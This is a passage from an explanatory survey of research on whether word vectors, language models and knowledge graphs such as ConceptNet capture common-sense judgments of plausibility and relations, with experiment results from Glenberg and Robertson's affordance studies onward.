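Each scenario has a setting and three versions of a sentence that differ in only a word or two. In another scenario, Mike is walking into a freezing wind and can't afford a scarf, so he covers his face with a ski-mask, a newspaper or a matchbook. Glenberg and Robertson represented each sentence by the average of its words' LSA vectors and computed the cosine between that average and the setting's vector. Landauer and Dumais had used cosines of this kind to measure how coherent a passage is.

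The three sentences share nearly all their words, so their cosines with the setting are bound to be similar. Glenberg and Robertson therefore also compared the two most important words, such as "face" and "newspaper". Twenty-four students rated every sentence from 1 (virtual nonsense) to 7 (completely sensible). They also rated how easily they could imagine the event, some before judging its sense and some after.

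| | Usual (clothes, ski-mask) | Unusual but possible (leaves, newspaper) | Impossible (water, matchbook) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine of sentence and setting | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.43 |
| Cosine of the two key words | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Rating, when students judged sense first | 6.10 | 4.32 | 1.31 |
| Rating, when they judged sense second | 6.52 | 4.84 | 1.19 |

The cosine of the key words separates the usual events from the others, as a measure of association should, but it doesn't separate the example with leaves from the one with water. Within each type of sentence, how easily people could imagine an event strongly predicted how sensible they rated it, with correlations from 0.90 to 0.96. LSA's cosines didn't correlate significantly with those ratings for any type of sentence.

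Glenberg and Robertson wrote the sentences to have similar LSA values, so the similar cosines are not a finding. The experiment shows that people easily tell apart events with similar cosines, but not that the vectors lack the information needed to distinguish them. Grand and colleagues ordered animals by size fairly well using GloVe vectors, and a similar scale might well place a newspaper above a matchbook. But someone would first have to realise that size matters for keeping the wind off your face.

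Matchbooks might also just be an odd choice of object. In a second experiment, Glenberg and Robertson used each object in both a sensible and a senseless sentence. In one scenario, Kate is cleaning her kitchen after a party. She can raise a broom to get gum off a ceiling tile, or kneel to scrape beer stains off a floor tile, but swapping the tiles makes both sentences strange. Forty students each saw only one sentence from each of 17 scenarios. Those who judged sense first gave the sensible sentences an average rating of 5.34 and the senseless ones 2.25, while the average cosines were 0.31 and 0.30. The lower rating is well above the bottom of the scale, perhaps because a ceiling tile, for example, could have fallen on the floor.

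A third experiment tested nouns used as verbs. "She booked the leg" makes sense if Lori's new table has one short leg and she notices a pile of hardcover books. It makes little sense if Lori is looking for a textbook and bangs her leg on a chair. With verbs like this one, students' paraphrases matched the intended meaning 96% of the time in the first kind of story and 13% in the second. The average cosines between sentence and story were again almost equal (0.47 and 0.46).

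### What a body can do with a newspaper

Glenberg and Robertson explain these judgments by affordances. A chair affords sitting to a human but not to an elephant. An adult can also hold it up to fend off a snarling dog, but a small child can't. On their account, a reader works out what each object in a sentence affords and checks whether the actions fit together to reach the goal. For example, Erik can't dry his feet with ordinary glasses. But he can if he is clowning around in a huge pair carved out of sponge, even though a static vector for "glasses" is the same in both cases.

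They also draw a stronger conclusion, that no system of symbols defined only by other symbols could make such judgments, because it lacks grounding in perception and action. As part of their argument, they consider a program that has thousands of facts and can reason from them. A matchbook consists of cardboard, people can recycle cardboard into newsprint, and a large sheet of newsprint can cover a face. The program could therefore conclude that a matchbook can cover a face, but readers don't draw that conclusion. The chain that connects a lemon to a tarnished coin has the same form, so evidently a chain of true statements isn't enough. However, this seems to be a difficulty rather than a proof of impossibility. The chain fails for Mike because he can't recycle cardboard while standing in the street, and a program could represent that too.

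Glenberg and Robertson considered the possibility, among other defences of LSA, that they had used the wrong number of dimensions. In the two scenarios they checked, reducing the dimensions from 419 to 50 raised all the cosines but didn't change whether the possible or the impossible sentence was closer to the setting. The sentence about leaves still had a slightly higher cosine than the one about water, and the sentence about the matchbook a slightly higher one than the sentence about the newspaper.

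Another defence is that these models are theories of what words mean, not of how meanings combine. Glenberg and Robertson attribute this view to Curt Burgess, who worked on HAL, a model that builds word vectors from counts of nearby words. Burgess replied to them in the same journal with *Theory and operational definitions in computational memory models* (2000). The defence is fair for HAL, since averaging the vectors of a sentence is a crude way to combine them and a better method might give better results. It is weaker for LSA, because Landauer had said that LSA also models how word meanings combine. Accepting the defence also means accepting that word vectors alone are not enough to judge an event, which is what matters for common-sense reasoning.

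### Two reasons for a zero

A man can swallow a candy or a paintball, but not a desk. Wang, Durrett and Erk (2018) use this example in *Modeling Semantic Plausibility by Injecting World Knowledge* to separate physical plausibility from selectional preference, which is how typical a noun is as the subject or object of a verb. Candy is a typical thing to swallow, while paintballs and desks are both atypical, even though swallowing a paintball is physically possible.

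A table of co-occurrences can't distinguish an unlikely event from an impossible one if nobody has written about either. A man could swallow a paintball but not a desk, yet both cells would contain zero, even after weighting by positive PMI.

Collecting more text helps only slowly, because there are so many possible events. Just 1,000 verbs and 10,000 nouns can form 100 billion combinations of subject, verb and object. If a collection of 6 billion words, like one of those used for GloVe, described a new event every ten words, it would contain 600 million events, and more than 99% of the combinations would still be missing. Most of the missing ones are probably absurd, but many are things people could do but had no reason to mention. Reporting bias also removes some ordinary events, while fairy tales and figures of speech add impossible ones.

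Similarity between words can fill some of the gaps. If text mentions people swallowing pills and candies, a program could infer that they can also swallow lozenges, because the words appear in similar contexts. The same kind of inference led to the conclusion that polystyrene is a good material for an umbrella. This inference is less likely to work for paintballs, since "paintball" probably appears near words for guns, masks and teams. A person can swallow a paintball because it is small, but overall similarity gives size no special weight.

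### Adding size, weight and rigidity

Wang and colleagues built a test from 150 verbs and 450 concrete nouns. Online workers suggested usual and unusual combinations of a verb with a subject or an object, and the researchers randomly combined these into whole events. Five people judged each event. The final set has 3,062 events on which most judges agreed, half of them plausible.

Wang and colleagues first trained a neural network on the GloVe vectors of the three words in each event. Networks of this design were among the best at predicting which events are typical, but this one judged only 68% of new events correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. As with the property classifiers, the vectors may contain more relevant information than the network learned to use, because it had fewer than 3,000 examples to learn from and each event was represented by 900 numbers.

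The researchers then added six properties of each noun: sentience, size, weight, rigidity, whether it is solid, liquid or gas, and whether it can be counted. People matched each noun to the closest of several landmarks, which for size were a watch, a book, a cat, a person, a jeep and a stadium. The network received the number of steps between the subject and the object on each scale. Knowing only which was larger would not have been enough, because a man is larger than both a cat and an ant but can hug only the cat.

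Adding these properties raised accuracy to 76%. Of the errors they corrected, 60% involved size or weight, such as a man hugging an ant, and 18% involved solids, liquids and gases, such as a monkey puffing smoke. Accuracy was still 74% when a program learned from only a fifth of the human-labelled data and estimated the other properties itself, although its estimates of the exact difference between two objects were right only 40% of the time.

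A gain of eight percentage points from 68% closes a quarter of the gap to a perfect score. About two thirds of the errors that remained common with every version of the network involved judgments that depend on more specialised properties. You can fry an egg but not a cup, because an egg is edible. A purse can contain scissors because it is hollow. A bear can hug a man but a horse can't, because of what each can do with its forelegs. Researchers could add a scale for each of these properties, but the list has no obvious end. Wang and colleagues tried learning edibility from a large amount of text, but this made other judgments worse because the network went back to favouring typical events.

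*Plausible-Parrots @ MSP2023* (2024) also argues that size and weight may not be enough for a model to learn how the subject and object of an event are related. It proposes labelling the type of action and the types of things taking part, and giving the model definitions of those labels. This may help with eggs and cups, which are different types of thing, but it is less clear that it would help with a paintball and a desk, which might both count as artefacts.

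### From single words to whole sentences

Researchers can check whether a language model gives "she filled up an old sweater with leaves" a higher probability than the same sentence with "water". Jones, Chang and colleagues (2022) repeated Glenberg and Robertson's experiment this way in *Distributional Semantics Still Can't Account for Affordances*. Of the models they tested, only GPT-3 was sensitive to the difference between possible and impossible actions, and it accounted for only a third of the effect on people's ratings.

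In *Event knowledge in large language models*, Kauf, Ivanova and colleagues (2022) tested models on pairs of sentences that contain the same words. In 128 pairs like "the teacher bought the laptop" and "the laptop bought the teacher", swapping the nouns usually makes the event impossible. In 129 pairs like "the nanny tutored the boy" and "the boy tutored the nanny", the swap makes the event unlikely. A model is right on a pair if it gives the plausible sentence the higher probability.

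The five language models averaged 96% on the mostly impossible events and 78% on the unlikely ones, compared with 100% and 95% for people's average ratings. Larger models did better on the unlikely events, and the largest, MPT, reached 84%. Kauf and colleagues also tried a method that averages the static vectors of the things most associated with the subject and verb, then computes the cosine between this average and the actual object's vector. It was right 73% of the time for the mostly impossible events and 62% for the unlikely ones. Static vectors can therefore help when a program uses them to represent the roles in an event, but the language models did much better.

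One sentence in each pair describes an ordinary event, so a model could pass without distinguishing possible events from impossible ones. It would only need to measure how unusual each event is, and a laptop buying a teacher is further from normal than a boy tutoring a nanny. The results therefore don't show that the language models captured possibility well and typicality less well. Glenberg and Robertson compared an unlikely event with an impossible one, using leaves and water, but this test has no such pairs.

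Kauf and colleagues also found that the scores for plausible and implausible sentences overlapped a lot across pairs. Word frequency and other features of the wording affect a sentence's probability, so no single cut-off separates plausible sentences from implausible ones.

### A parking ticket from the brake

In *Not quite Sherlock Holmes*, Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues (2025) tested the hard cases, where the impossible word is more closely associated with the setting than the possible one. For example, a brake has more to do with cars than an explorer does, but only the explorer could give a car a parking ticket. Michaelov and colleagues point out that Glenberg and Robertson had balanced how related the possible and impossible words were to the setting, which prevents a program from succeeding through association alone but leaves out these cases.

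The English test has 154 sentences, each with five different endings. "The cure for the disease was discovered by the" can end with "doctor", which is typical, or with "patient" or "guest", which are possible but unusual. It can also end with "medication" or "stamp", which are impossible because they aren't alive. Of the last four, only "patient" and "medication" are related to the rest of the sentence. A smaller test uses 57 pairs in Mandarin.

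Michaelov and colleagues tested 35 base models, which learn only to predict text and have no further training in answering questions. They also studied Pythia, a family of models that researchers can examine at many stages of training. These are the results for a fully trained Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters:

| Possible ending | Impossible ending | How often the possible sentence was more probable |
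|---|---|---|
| doctor | stamp | 99% |
| doctor | medication | 93% |
| patient | stamp | 96% |
| patient | medication | 71% |
| guest | stamp | 75% |
| guest | medication | 28% |

All the base models scored at or below chance in both languages on the hard case, shown in the last row. Mistral NeMo, for example, got 38% of the Mandarin pairs right.

Michaelov and colleagues tested whether relatedness caused the errors. They used LSA to measure how related each word in a pair was to the rest of the sentence, and accounted for how typical and common the words were. The more related the impossible word was, the more often the models got the pair wrong. The LSA cosine, a measure from the 1990s, therefore helps predict the errors of models released in 2024. These models process whole sentences and are sensitive to word order, but their probabilities still partly reflect word association.

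More parameters and more training did not solve the problem. The 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model got 47% of the hard pairs right before training, when it was effectively guessing, and 28% after training. The smallest Pythia model, with 14 million parameters, got 30% after training. On the other comparisons, accuracy generally rose with training, and the largest models tended to do best.

Associations between words also affect what people expect to read. Michaelov and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which people read about visiting an art museum after waiting in a long "painting" or a long "toothbrush". Both endings are nonsense, but readers' responses showed that they expected "painting" more. People differ from word embeddings in that they can still say afterwards that neither ending makes sense.

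In every impossible event in this test, a lifeless thing does something only a living being can do. Water in a sweater is impossible for a different reason, and the models might do better or worse on it. Some of the sentences could also be read figuratively, although people checked that the English ones seemed implausible.

The use of sentence probabilities is a more serious limitation. A language model learns to predict what people write, and in texts about cures, they may write almost anything about medication but hardly ever mention guests. A model could represent that medication can't discover anything and still give a sentence in which it does a higher probability than one about a guest. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that sentence probability is a poor guide to possibility when the topic favours the impossible word, but much weaker evidence that the models can't tell possible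 events from impossible ones.

### Impossible and inconceivable

Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025) report more favourable results for sentence probabilities in *Shades of Zero*. They wrote 70 phrases such as "baking a cake inside" and gave each one four endings, making the event probable, improbable, impossible or inconceivable. An impossible event, such as a magician levitating a feather by thought, can still be imagined, but an inconceivable one, such as levitating it with the number five, makes no sense in any world.

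A group of 149 people sorted the events into the four categories, with "nonsense" as the label for inconceivable ones. Another 50 people rated each event's likelihood from 0 to 100.

| Category | Baking a cake inside... | People who chose this category | Average likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probable | an oven | 96% | 92.2 |
| Improbable | an air fryer | 55% | 45.6 |
| Impossible | a freezer | 63% | 5.0 |
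| Inconceivable | a sigh | 83% | 4.2 |

People usually distinguished impossible events from inconceivable ones, even though they rated both as almost equally unlikely, so they can't have sorted events by those ratings alone. The boundaries between categories are also fuzzy. People called 12% of the impossible events improbable and 7% of the improbable events impossible, so a program shouldn't be expected to match the researchers' labels every time.

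Hu and colleagues then measured how surprising each ending was to five language models, from a small GPT-2 to a version of Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters. Surprisal is the negative logarithm of a probability:

S(ending | beginning) = −log P(ending | beginning)

The researchers averaged surprisal over the pieces a model splits each ending into, so that longer endings would not automatically seem less probable. In all five models, average surprisal rose from probable to improbable to impossible to inconceivable events.

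A sixth model only counted sequences of words in a collection of 2.6 trillion words and word pieces, and its probabilities did not reliably separate the four categories. This supports the argument about zeros, because even a collection that large contains too few descriptions of these events for counting to work. The neural models must have generalised from other sentences. The frequency of the endings does not explain the neural models' success either, since the inconceivable endings were the most common of the four in text.

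Hu's and Michaelov's results are compatible. Hu and colleagues report averages over many events, and they didn't choose impossible endings that fit the topic better than the improbable ones. Sentence probabilities apparently contain information about whether an event is possible, but association can outweigh it in a particular sentence.

Hu and colleagues also followed a model called OLMo through its training. The distinction between improbable and impossible events emerged later than the other distinctions. Young children have trouble with the same distinction and tend to call improbable events impossible.

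### A direction for possibility

If sentence probability mixes possibility with other things, the two might be easier to separate inside the model. Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Is This Just Fantasy?*, looked for directions in the models' activations, much as Grand and colleagues had looked for a direction from safe to dangerous among word vectors. They gave a model pairs of sentences from Hu's materials, such as one about an improbable event and one about an impossible event, and recorded its activations at the final full stop. Averaging the differences gives a direction:

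d = (1/n) Σ (rᵢ − sᵢ)

Here rᵢ and sᵢ are the activations for the two sentences in pair i, and n is the number of pairs. To classify a new pair, they computed the dot product of each sentence's activations with d and checked which was larger. They made a separate direction d for every two of the four categories.

In models with at least 2 billion parameters, these directions separated the categories in three other sets of sentences at least as well as sentence probability did. They also worked on the English sentences that Michaelov and colleagues used for the hard case, where probability was systematically misleading. Results for smaller models were mixed.

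Lepori and colleagues then used three of the directions to predict how many people would call an event possible. They fitted the prediction to people's answers about other events, and did the same with sentence probability for comparison. These are examples they give for Gemma 2, a model from Google with 9 billion parameters:

| Someone is about to... | People who said it was possible | Predicted from the directions | Predicted from sentence probability |
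|---|---|---|---|
| clean a road | 97% | 94% | 62% |
| clean a cloud | 5% | 9% | 57% |
| stay awake for 5 days | 53% | 67% | 63% |
| stay awake for 5 years | 5% | 25% | 60% |

The comparison slightly favours the directions because they provide three numbers for each sentence, while probability provides one. But three random directions did worse, so the extra numbers don't explain the result. For example, the activations separate the cloud sentence from the road sentence even though the two have similar probabilities.

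The success on Michaelov's sentences is less decisive than it looks. Lepori and colleagues class a brake that hands out parking tickets as inconceivable, not merely impossible, and models learn to separate inconceivable events from the rest early in training. The boundary between improbable and impossible events, where the examples of the leaves and the water fall, is again the last to emerge. The directions along which a model's activations vary most on Wikipedia text also did well on the hard pairs, even though Lepori and colleagues used examples of the categories only to choose among those directions. It is also hard to say what the direction from improbable to impossible represents, because it correlates with several things, including how likely an event seems, how easy it is to imagine and whether the sentence is grammatical.

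A direction could also exist in the activations without affecting what the model writes. As a first check, Lepori and colleagues added the directions to the activations of two models while the models completed sentences. A smaller Gemma 2 model normally completed "someone measured the furniture using a" with "tape measure". When they added the direction for impossible events, its completions included "telescope" and "microscope". The effect wasn't reliable. A Llama model still completed "someone hit the ball with a" with "bat" when they added the direction for inconceivable events.

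### Answering a question about an event

The experiments with sentence probabilities and activations measure a model's response to a sentence without letting it reason first. When asked whether a sweater full of water would make a good pillow, a model that answers questions can first work out that wool leaks. Low accuracy on the hard pairs therefore doesn't predict how well such a model would answer.

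The Conversation's *It takes a body to understand the world* (2023) argues that a model without a body can't work out for itself which objects fold or what else people can do with them, such as fanning a flame with a paper map. A version of the essay in The Decoder, *Why ChatGPT and other language AIs don't know what they're saying*, describes GPT-4 wrongly answering that a cup with its bottom cut off would hold water better than a light bulb with its bottom cut off. The cup would leak, but the bulb could be turned upside down and used as a small bowl.

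One answer from a 2023 model is weak evidence about later models, and it can't show that the model made the mistake because it has no body. But inventing new uses for objects is a sensible way to test a model. Glenberg and Robertson published the examples of Marissa's sweater and Mike's newspaper in 2000, so a model that judges them correctly today may have been trained on text about them.

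## Adding recorded facts and explicit relations

Word vectors leave relations implicit, so a program has to recover them by subtraction or with a classifier. A knowledge graph records them explicitly, as facts of the form concept, relation, concept, such as (dog, HasA, tail). *ConceptNet 5.5* (Speer, Chin and Havasi, 2016) describes a widely used graph of general knowledge with over 21 million facts about 8 million words and phrases in many languages. It has 36 main relations, such as PartOf, UsedFor and Causes. About 18 million of the facts come from Wiktionary, a volunteer-written dictionary, and many of those are about words, for example that "leaves" is a form of "leaf". Facts like "a car is used for driving" come mostly from volunteers who typed them in and from online games for collecting common knowledge.

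### Chains of facts

In this format, three facts could connect a lemon to a tarnished coin: (lemon, HasA, acid), (acid, CapableOf, dissolve tarnish) and (tarnish, AtLocation, copper coin). A program that follows them can conclude that a lemon might clean the coin, because what is true of acid is generally true of the acid in a lemon. Cosine similarity doesn't support this kind of inference, since two words that are both close to a third aren't necessarily close to each other.

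Even this short chain has a gap, because "dissolve tarnish" and "tarnish" are separate entries. ConceptNet has the same problem with different forms of a word and records extra facts to connect them. For example, (car, UsedFor, driving), (driving, FormOf, drive) and (drive, HasPrerequisite, have license) together link a car to a licence.

A chain of true facts can still lead to a bad conclusion, as when Glenberg and Robertson's imagined program recycled a matchbook into newsprint. There are also far too many chains to check. In *Approximate and selective reasoning on knowledge graphs*, Freitas, da Silva and colleagues (2015) counted the paths from "city" to "country" in an earlier version of ConceptNet and found 23 with two steps, 588 with three and 19,935 with four. Researchers have therefore tried to combine graphs, which have named relations, with vectors, which provide a quick estimate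 of which concepts are relevant to each other.

### Pulling linked words together

The simplest combination moves the vectors of linked words closer together. Faruqui, Dodge and colleagues (2014), in *Retrofitting Word Vectors to Semantic Lexicons*, start with finished vectors from any method and look for new ones that minimise

Ψ = Σᵢ [ αᵢ |qᵢ − q̂ᵢ|² + Σⱼ βᵢⱼ |qᵢ − qⱼ|² ]

Here q̂ᵢ is a word's original vector, qᵢ is its new one, and the inner sum runs over the words linked to it. The α term penalises moving a word far from where its contexts put it, and the β terms penalise distance between linked words. Faruqui and colleagues set α to 1 and β to 1 divided by the word's number of links. Their update rule then becomes very simple:

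qᵢ = ½ (q̂ᵢ + average of the linked words' current vectors)

About ten rounds of this are enough and take a few seconds for 100,000 words. Two words linked only to each other end up a third as far apart as they started. If "yellow" were the only word linked to "lemon" and the only word linked to "taxi", the distance between lemon and taxi would halve. But in a real graph "lemon" has many links, and "yellow" moves its vector no more strongly than "peel" or "tree" does. The formula doesn't use the names of relations, so the new vector doesn't record why any of these words moved it.

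These are some of the word2vec results. The paraphrases come from a database that pairs English words that share a foreign translation, such as "jailed" and "imprisoned". WordNet is a hand-built dictionary of synonyms and other relations.

| Test | word2vec alone | With paraphrases | With WordNet synonyms |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEN | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.69 |
| WordSim-353 | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| TOEFL synonyms | 85% | 96% | 95% |
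| Grammatical analogies | 74% | 72% | 60% |

The large gain on the TOEFL questions is unsurprising, since a list of synonyms is close to an answer key for a synonym test. Faruqui and colleagues attribute the loss on analogies like "walking" and "walked" to adding information about meaning to a task about grammar. Moving "walking" towards its synonyms also changes its offset from "walked", so offsets between such pairs that were roughly parallel may no longer be.

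Speer and colleagues extended retrofitting to ConceptNet, applying it to both word2vec and GloVe vectors and merging the results into a set called ConceptNet Numberbatch. A word that appears in the graph but not in the original vectors gets its position entirely from its neighbours. Because retrofitting tends to move every vector towards well-connected words like "person", they subtracted the average vector afterwards.

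Numberbatch's scores correlated with human ratings at 0.87 on MEN and 0.83 on WordSim-353, about as high as the best text-embedding models in Ranjan's tests nine years later. An updated version won both parts of a competition on word similarity within and across languages, according to *ConceptNet at SemEval-2017 Task 2* (2017). But MEN and WordSim-353 mostly measure relatedness, and Speer and colleagues note that a program also learns mainly relatedness from which words ConceptNet links.

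Two other tests give a better idea of how much this helps with reasoning. On 374 analogy questions of the kind once used in the SAT, a US college admission test, Numberbatch got 56.1% right, compared with 48.6% for word2vec and 57.0% for the average college applicant. Numberbatch did not use relation labels, and Speer and colleagues expected a method that used them to do better. In the Story Cloze Test, a program reads four sentences and picks the more sensible of two endings, which people find very easy. A program that picked the ending whose average vector was closer to the story's was right 59.4% of the time with Numberbatch and 59.9% with vectors learned from text alone. So on this test, the facts in ConceptNet gave no advantage when the program could use them only through the closeness of vectors.

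Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2016), in *Commonsense Knowledge Enhanced Embeddings for Solving Pronoun Disambiguation Problems*, had more success with a harder task. In one problem, Mrs. March gives a mother tea and gruel while "she" dresses the baby as if it were her own, and the program has to identify "she". Standard programs for resolving pronouns got about 45% of such problems right, close to guessing. Liu and colleagues trained word vectors on Wikipedia while constraining them to fit facts from ConceptNet, WordNet and a collection of causes and effects, and got 66.7% right. Their method also compares the contexts of the pronoun and the candidates, so the improvement can't be attributed to the added facts alone.

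Researchers can also learn vectors from the labelled facts. Shen and Kejriwal (2020) did this with 4 million facts in *A Data-Driven Study of Commonsense Knowledge using the ConceptNet Knowledge Base*. They found that facts with the relation Desires were virtually indistinguishable in the vector space from facts with NotDesires. A trained classifier could still separate them, so the vectors contained the difference.

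### Using vectors to choose which facts to follow

Freitas and colleagues leave the graph unchanged and use vectors to choose a path through it. In their example, a program is given the fact that John Smith is an engineer and must answer whether he has a degree. If no single fact connects engineers to degrees, the program needs a chain of links from "engineer" to "degree", and most of the links from "engineer" don't help answer this question.

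Their algorithm starts at the source word and looks up everything linked to it. It keeps only the neighbours whose cosine with the target word is above 0.05, then repeats the process from each of those until it reaches the target or a maximum number of steps. It ranks the finished paths by the sum of the cosines between each word on the path and the target. Each word's vector has one entry per Wikipedia article, and the entry measures how important the word is in that article.

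For example, "battle" has 230 neighbours in ConceptNet. When searching for paths to "war", the algorithm keeps "conflict" (0.172), "army" (0.135) and "Iraq" (0.061) but drops "video game" (0.006). It keeps 20 of the 167 three-step paths between the two words. A stricter version, which requires each word to be closer to the target than the last, keeps four paths, including one from "battle" through "army" and "military" to "war".

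Freitas and colleagues tested 51 word pairs in both directions. Two people judged whether the words on each path were closely related to the words at both ends and neither too specific nor too general.

| Steps in path | Average share of paths kept | Kept paths judged meaningful |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60% | 96% |
| 3 | 15% | 83% |
| 4 | 2% | 74% |

The vectors are evidently good for filtering out irrelevant paths, and they filter out more as the number of paths grows. But a path of related words is not necessarily a sound argument. The algorithm ignores the names of the relations when it chooses a path, and one of the four paths that pass the strict test is "battle, peace, conflict, war". It also drops "result in loss of life" (0.007), one of the more important facts about battles.

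The threshold probably works best for concepts that are fairly close. To get from the lemon to the coin, the program would have to keep "acid", which it would do only if the cosine between "acid" and "coin" were high enough. In a long chain between distant concepts, the early steps may be only weakly related to the target.

Vectors can also help when a fact is missing. For 39 pairs such as "mayor" and "city", Freitas and colleagues searched all of ConceptNet for entries close to the pair, whether or not the graph linked them. On average, 57% of the results, such as "council" and "borough", were strongly related to both words. ConceptNet had explicit links for only about 4% of these strongly related results, so the graph had many gaps. A cosine can fill such a gap, but it doesn't specify how the words are related.

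Sometimes the database limits the choices enough that this matters little. *Distributional-Relational Models* (Freitas, Handschuh and Curry, 2015) gives the example of a question about Bill Clinton's daughter, asked of a database with no "daughter" relation. Among the relations the database has for Clinton, "childOf" is the most similar to "daughter", with a score of 0.033, followed by "sonOf" at 0.011 and "occupation" at 0.004. The program picks "childOf" and finds Chelsea. If Clinton also had a son, the program would presumably return him too.

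### A vector for each pair of words

One weakness of named relations is that they are coarse. One SAT question asks which pair is most like wing and air, from options including lung and breath, engine and jet, and flipper and water. Ushio, Camacho-Collados and Schockaert (2023), in *RelBERT*, point out that ConceptNet's UsedFor relation fits all of these. The best answer is flipper and water, because a wing moves an animal through air as a flipper moves one through water, but ConceptNet has no relation that specific.

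A vector could capture such differences if it represented the pair instead of each word. An older method, latent relational analysis, builds a vector for the pair by counting the phrases that connect the two words, so it needs text where they appear together. RelBERT gets its vectors from RoBERTa, a language model pretrained on a large amount of text. It puts the two words into a template sentence about discovering the relation between them, leaves a blank for the relation, and averages the contextual vectors of the rest of the sentence.

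Ushio and colleagues trained the model so that pairs with the same relation get similar vectors. For a pair a and another pair p with the same relation, training reduces

L = −log [ e^(cos(a, p)/τ) / (e^(cos(a, p)/τ) + Σₙ e^(cos(a, n)/τ)) ]

where each n is a pair that doesn't have the relation, and τ, which they set to 0.5, controls how strongly differences in cosine count. For example, training should bring "building, wall" closer to "movie, scene", since both are a whole and a part, and move it away from "smooth, rough". The examples came from 79 relations, with ten typical pairs for each.

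They compared RelBERT with offsets between fastText vectors, which are static and partly based on the spelling of words. All the tests are multiple choice, but the number of options varies.

| Test | Guessing | fastText offsets | RelBERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAT analogies | 20% | 47% | 73% |
| BATS, encyclopedic relations | 25% | 72% | 71% |
| BATS, lexicographic relations | 25% | 34% | 72% |
| Relations from ConceptNet | 6% | 15% | 48% |
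| Scientific and metaphorical analogies | 3% | 22% | 27% |

RelBERT does much better than offsets on lexicographic relations such as parts and opposites, where Fournier and colleagues had found hardly any parallel offsets. It has no advantage on encyclopedic facts such as capitals, which offsets handle well. The comparison favours RelBERT because its training included parts and opposites, while the offsets had no training on relations. But RelBERT could still recognise a relation after Ushio and colleagues removed all examples of that relation from its training. Much of its information about relations therefore seems to come from RoBERTa, with the examples mainly training it to encode that information as a vector.

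Training can also adjust static vectors to fit known relations. For their study of the parallelogram, Liu and colleagues collected 4,422 related word pairs, most of them suggested by a language model, and combined them into 123,454 analogies. They used the analogies to learn one transformation for all of GloVe's vectors, but it only slightly improved how well parallelograms predicted people's ratings.

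### Chains of relation vectors

RelBERT beats the offsets by only about five points on the scientific and metaphorical analogies, which compare different domains, such as the solar system and the atom. It also has trouble when the two words in a pair are only indirectly connected. *Solving Hard Analogy Questions with Relation Embedding Chains* (Kumar and Schockaert, 2023) gives an example in which RelBERT can represent how "umbrella" relates to "rain" but not how it relates to "cloudy". People connect "umbrella" and "cloudy" through rain, because umbrellas keep rain off and rain only falls when it is cloudy. Kumar and Schockaert therefore represent the relation as a chain, as in a knowledge graph, but give each link a RelBERT vector instead of a name.

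RelBERT produces a vector for any two words, related or not, so the first step is to identify which vectors to trust. A classifier trained using about 11,000 related pairs from GPT-4 distinguishes vectors for related pairs from vectors for mismatched ones. It gives "horse, pony" a score of 0.99 and "time, fine", which only sound alike, 0.01.

To find words in the middle, they start with ConceptNet's links. For each word in the question, they then take about 500 of its nearest neighbours by cosine similarity and add a link wherever the classifier's score is above 0.75. This adds links that ConceptNet lacked, such as "disinfectant" to "sterilization". They also let a word's five nearest neighbours stand in for it, so a link to "cloud" can also be used for "cloudy".

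Suppose one chain goes from a to b through c, and another from x to y through z. Their similarity is

min( cos(r_ac, r_xz), cos(r_cb, r_zy) )

where r_ac is the RelBERT vector for a and c. Taking the minimum means that both steps have to match. To compare two word pairs, the program finds the best match for each chain of the first pair among the chains of the second and adds up the scores. In another version, a small network compresses all of a pair's chains into one vector.

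Kumar and Schockaert sorted the questions in seven sets of analogies by how far the classifier trusted the RelBERT vectors behind RelBERT's answer. These are the average accuracies:

| Trust in RelBERT's vectors | RelBERT | Compressed chains | Chains compared directly | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.25 | 31% | 42% | 45% | 60% |
| 0.25 to 0.5 | 46% | 45% | 47% | 61% |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | 59% | 58% | 57% | 65% |
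| Above 0.75 | 71% | 68% | 61% | 73% |

Chains improve accuracy when the direct relation is unclear but reduce it when the relation is clear. Using RelBERT for the easier half of the scale and comparing chains directly for the harder half raised accuracy on the SAT questions only from 73.6% to 74.2%. The gain was about two to four points on two sets of school and graduate-level questions. GPT-4 did best on average, though some of the questions may have been in its training data.

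Chains help less with analogies between distant concepts. On the hardest scientific and metaphorical analogies, RelBERT got 23% right and direct comparison of chains got 19%. Even GPT-4 got only 24%. A chain between two words in the same domain doesn't seem to help much in matching that domain to another.

The experiment also tests ConceptNet's labels. With paths from ConceptNet alone, accuracy on the SAT questions was 40% when the names of the relations had to match and 57% when RelBERT vectors were compared instead. With only the links that Kumar and Schockaert had added from word vectors and the classifier, accuracy was 61%. The idea of a chain was therefore more useful here than the recorded facts, which were incomplete and often unreliable.

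### What holds of one wine

Another way to fill a gap in a graph is to borrow a fact from a similar concept. *Commonsense reasoning based on betweenness and direction in distributional models* (Schockaert and Derrac, 2015) gives the example of a program that has stored the fact that Cabernet Sauvignon goes well with grilled steak. Since grilled and barbecued steak are similar, the program infers that the wine will also go with barbecued steak. Günther and colleagues' example of the polystyrene umbrella depends on the same kind of inference.

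Schockaert and Derrac see two main limits to this approach. The program must already have the relevant fact about a similar enough case, and the relevant kind of similarity depends on the question. Red and white Burgundy, for example, are similar in some ways but go with very different food. The toy lime came out yellow for the same reason.

They suggest two further patterns of inference. If undergraduates and PhD students in the UK are both exempt from council tax, master's students are probably exempt too, because they fall between the two. If it is illegal to sell beer to someone, it is presumably illegal to sell them whisky, which is stronger. In a vector space, the first pattern depends on a concept being close to the straight line between two known cases, and the second depends on a difference that points in a known direction.

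To test this, Schockaert and Derrac built vectors for 1,383 types of place from the tags on 22.8 million photographs, then had programs assign the places to categories. A program that copied the category of the most similar place classed a veterinarian as a shop, because the nearest match was a photography lab. A program that used betweenness placed the veterinarian between an animal shelter and an emergency room and chose the right category. It also placed a music school between an auditorium and an elementary school, although the most similar place was a jazz club.

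The overall gains were small. On two of the category sets, betweenness raised the F-score from 0.715 to 0.730 and from 0.372 to 0.400. When a known case is very similar, both methods usually give the same answer. Betweenness alone also can't solve the problem of relevance. If the vector for "lime" lay between those for two yellow fruits, the method would still predict that limes are yellow.

### New facts and reworded ones

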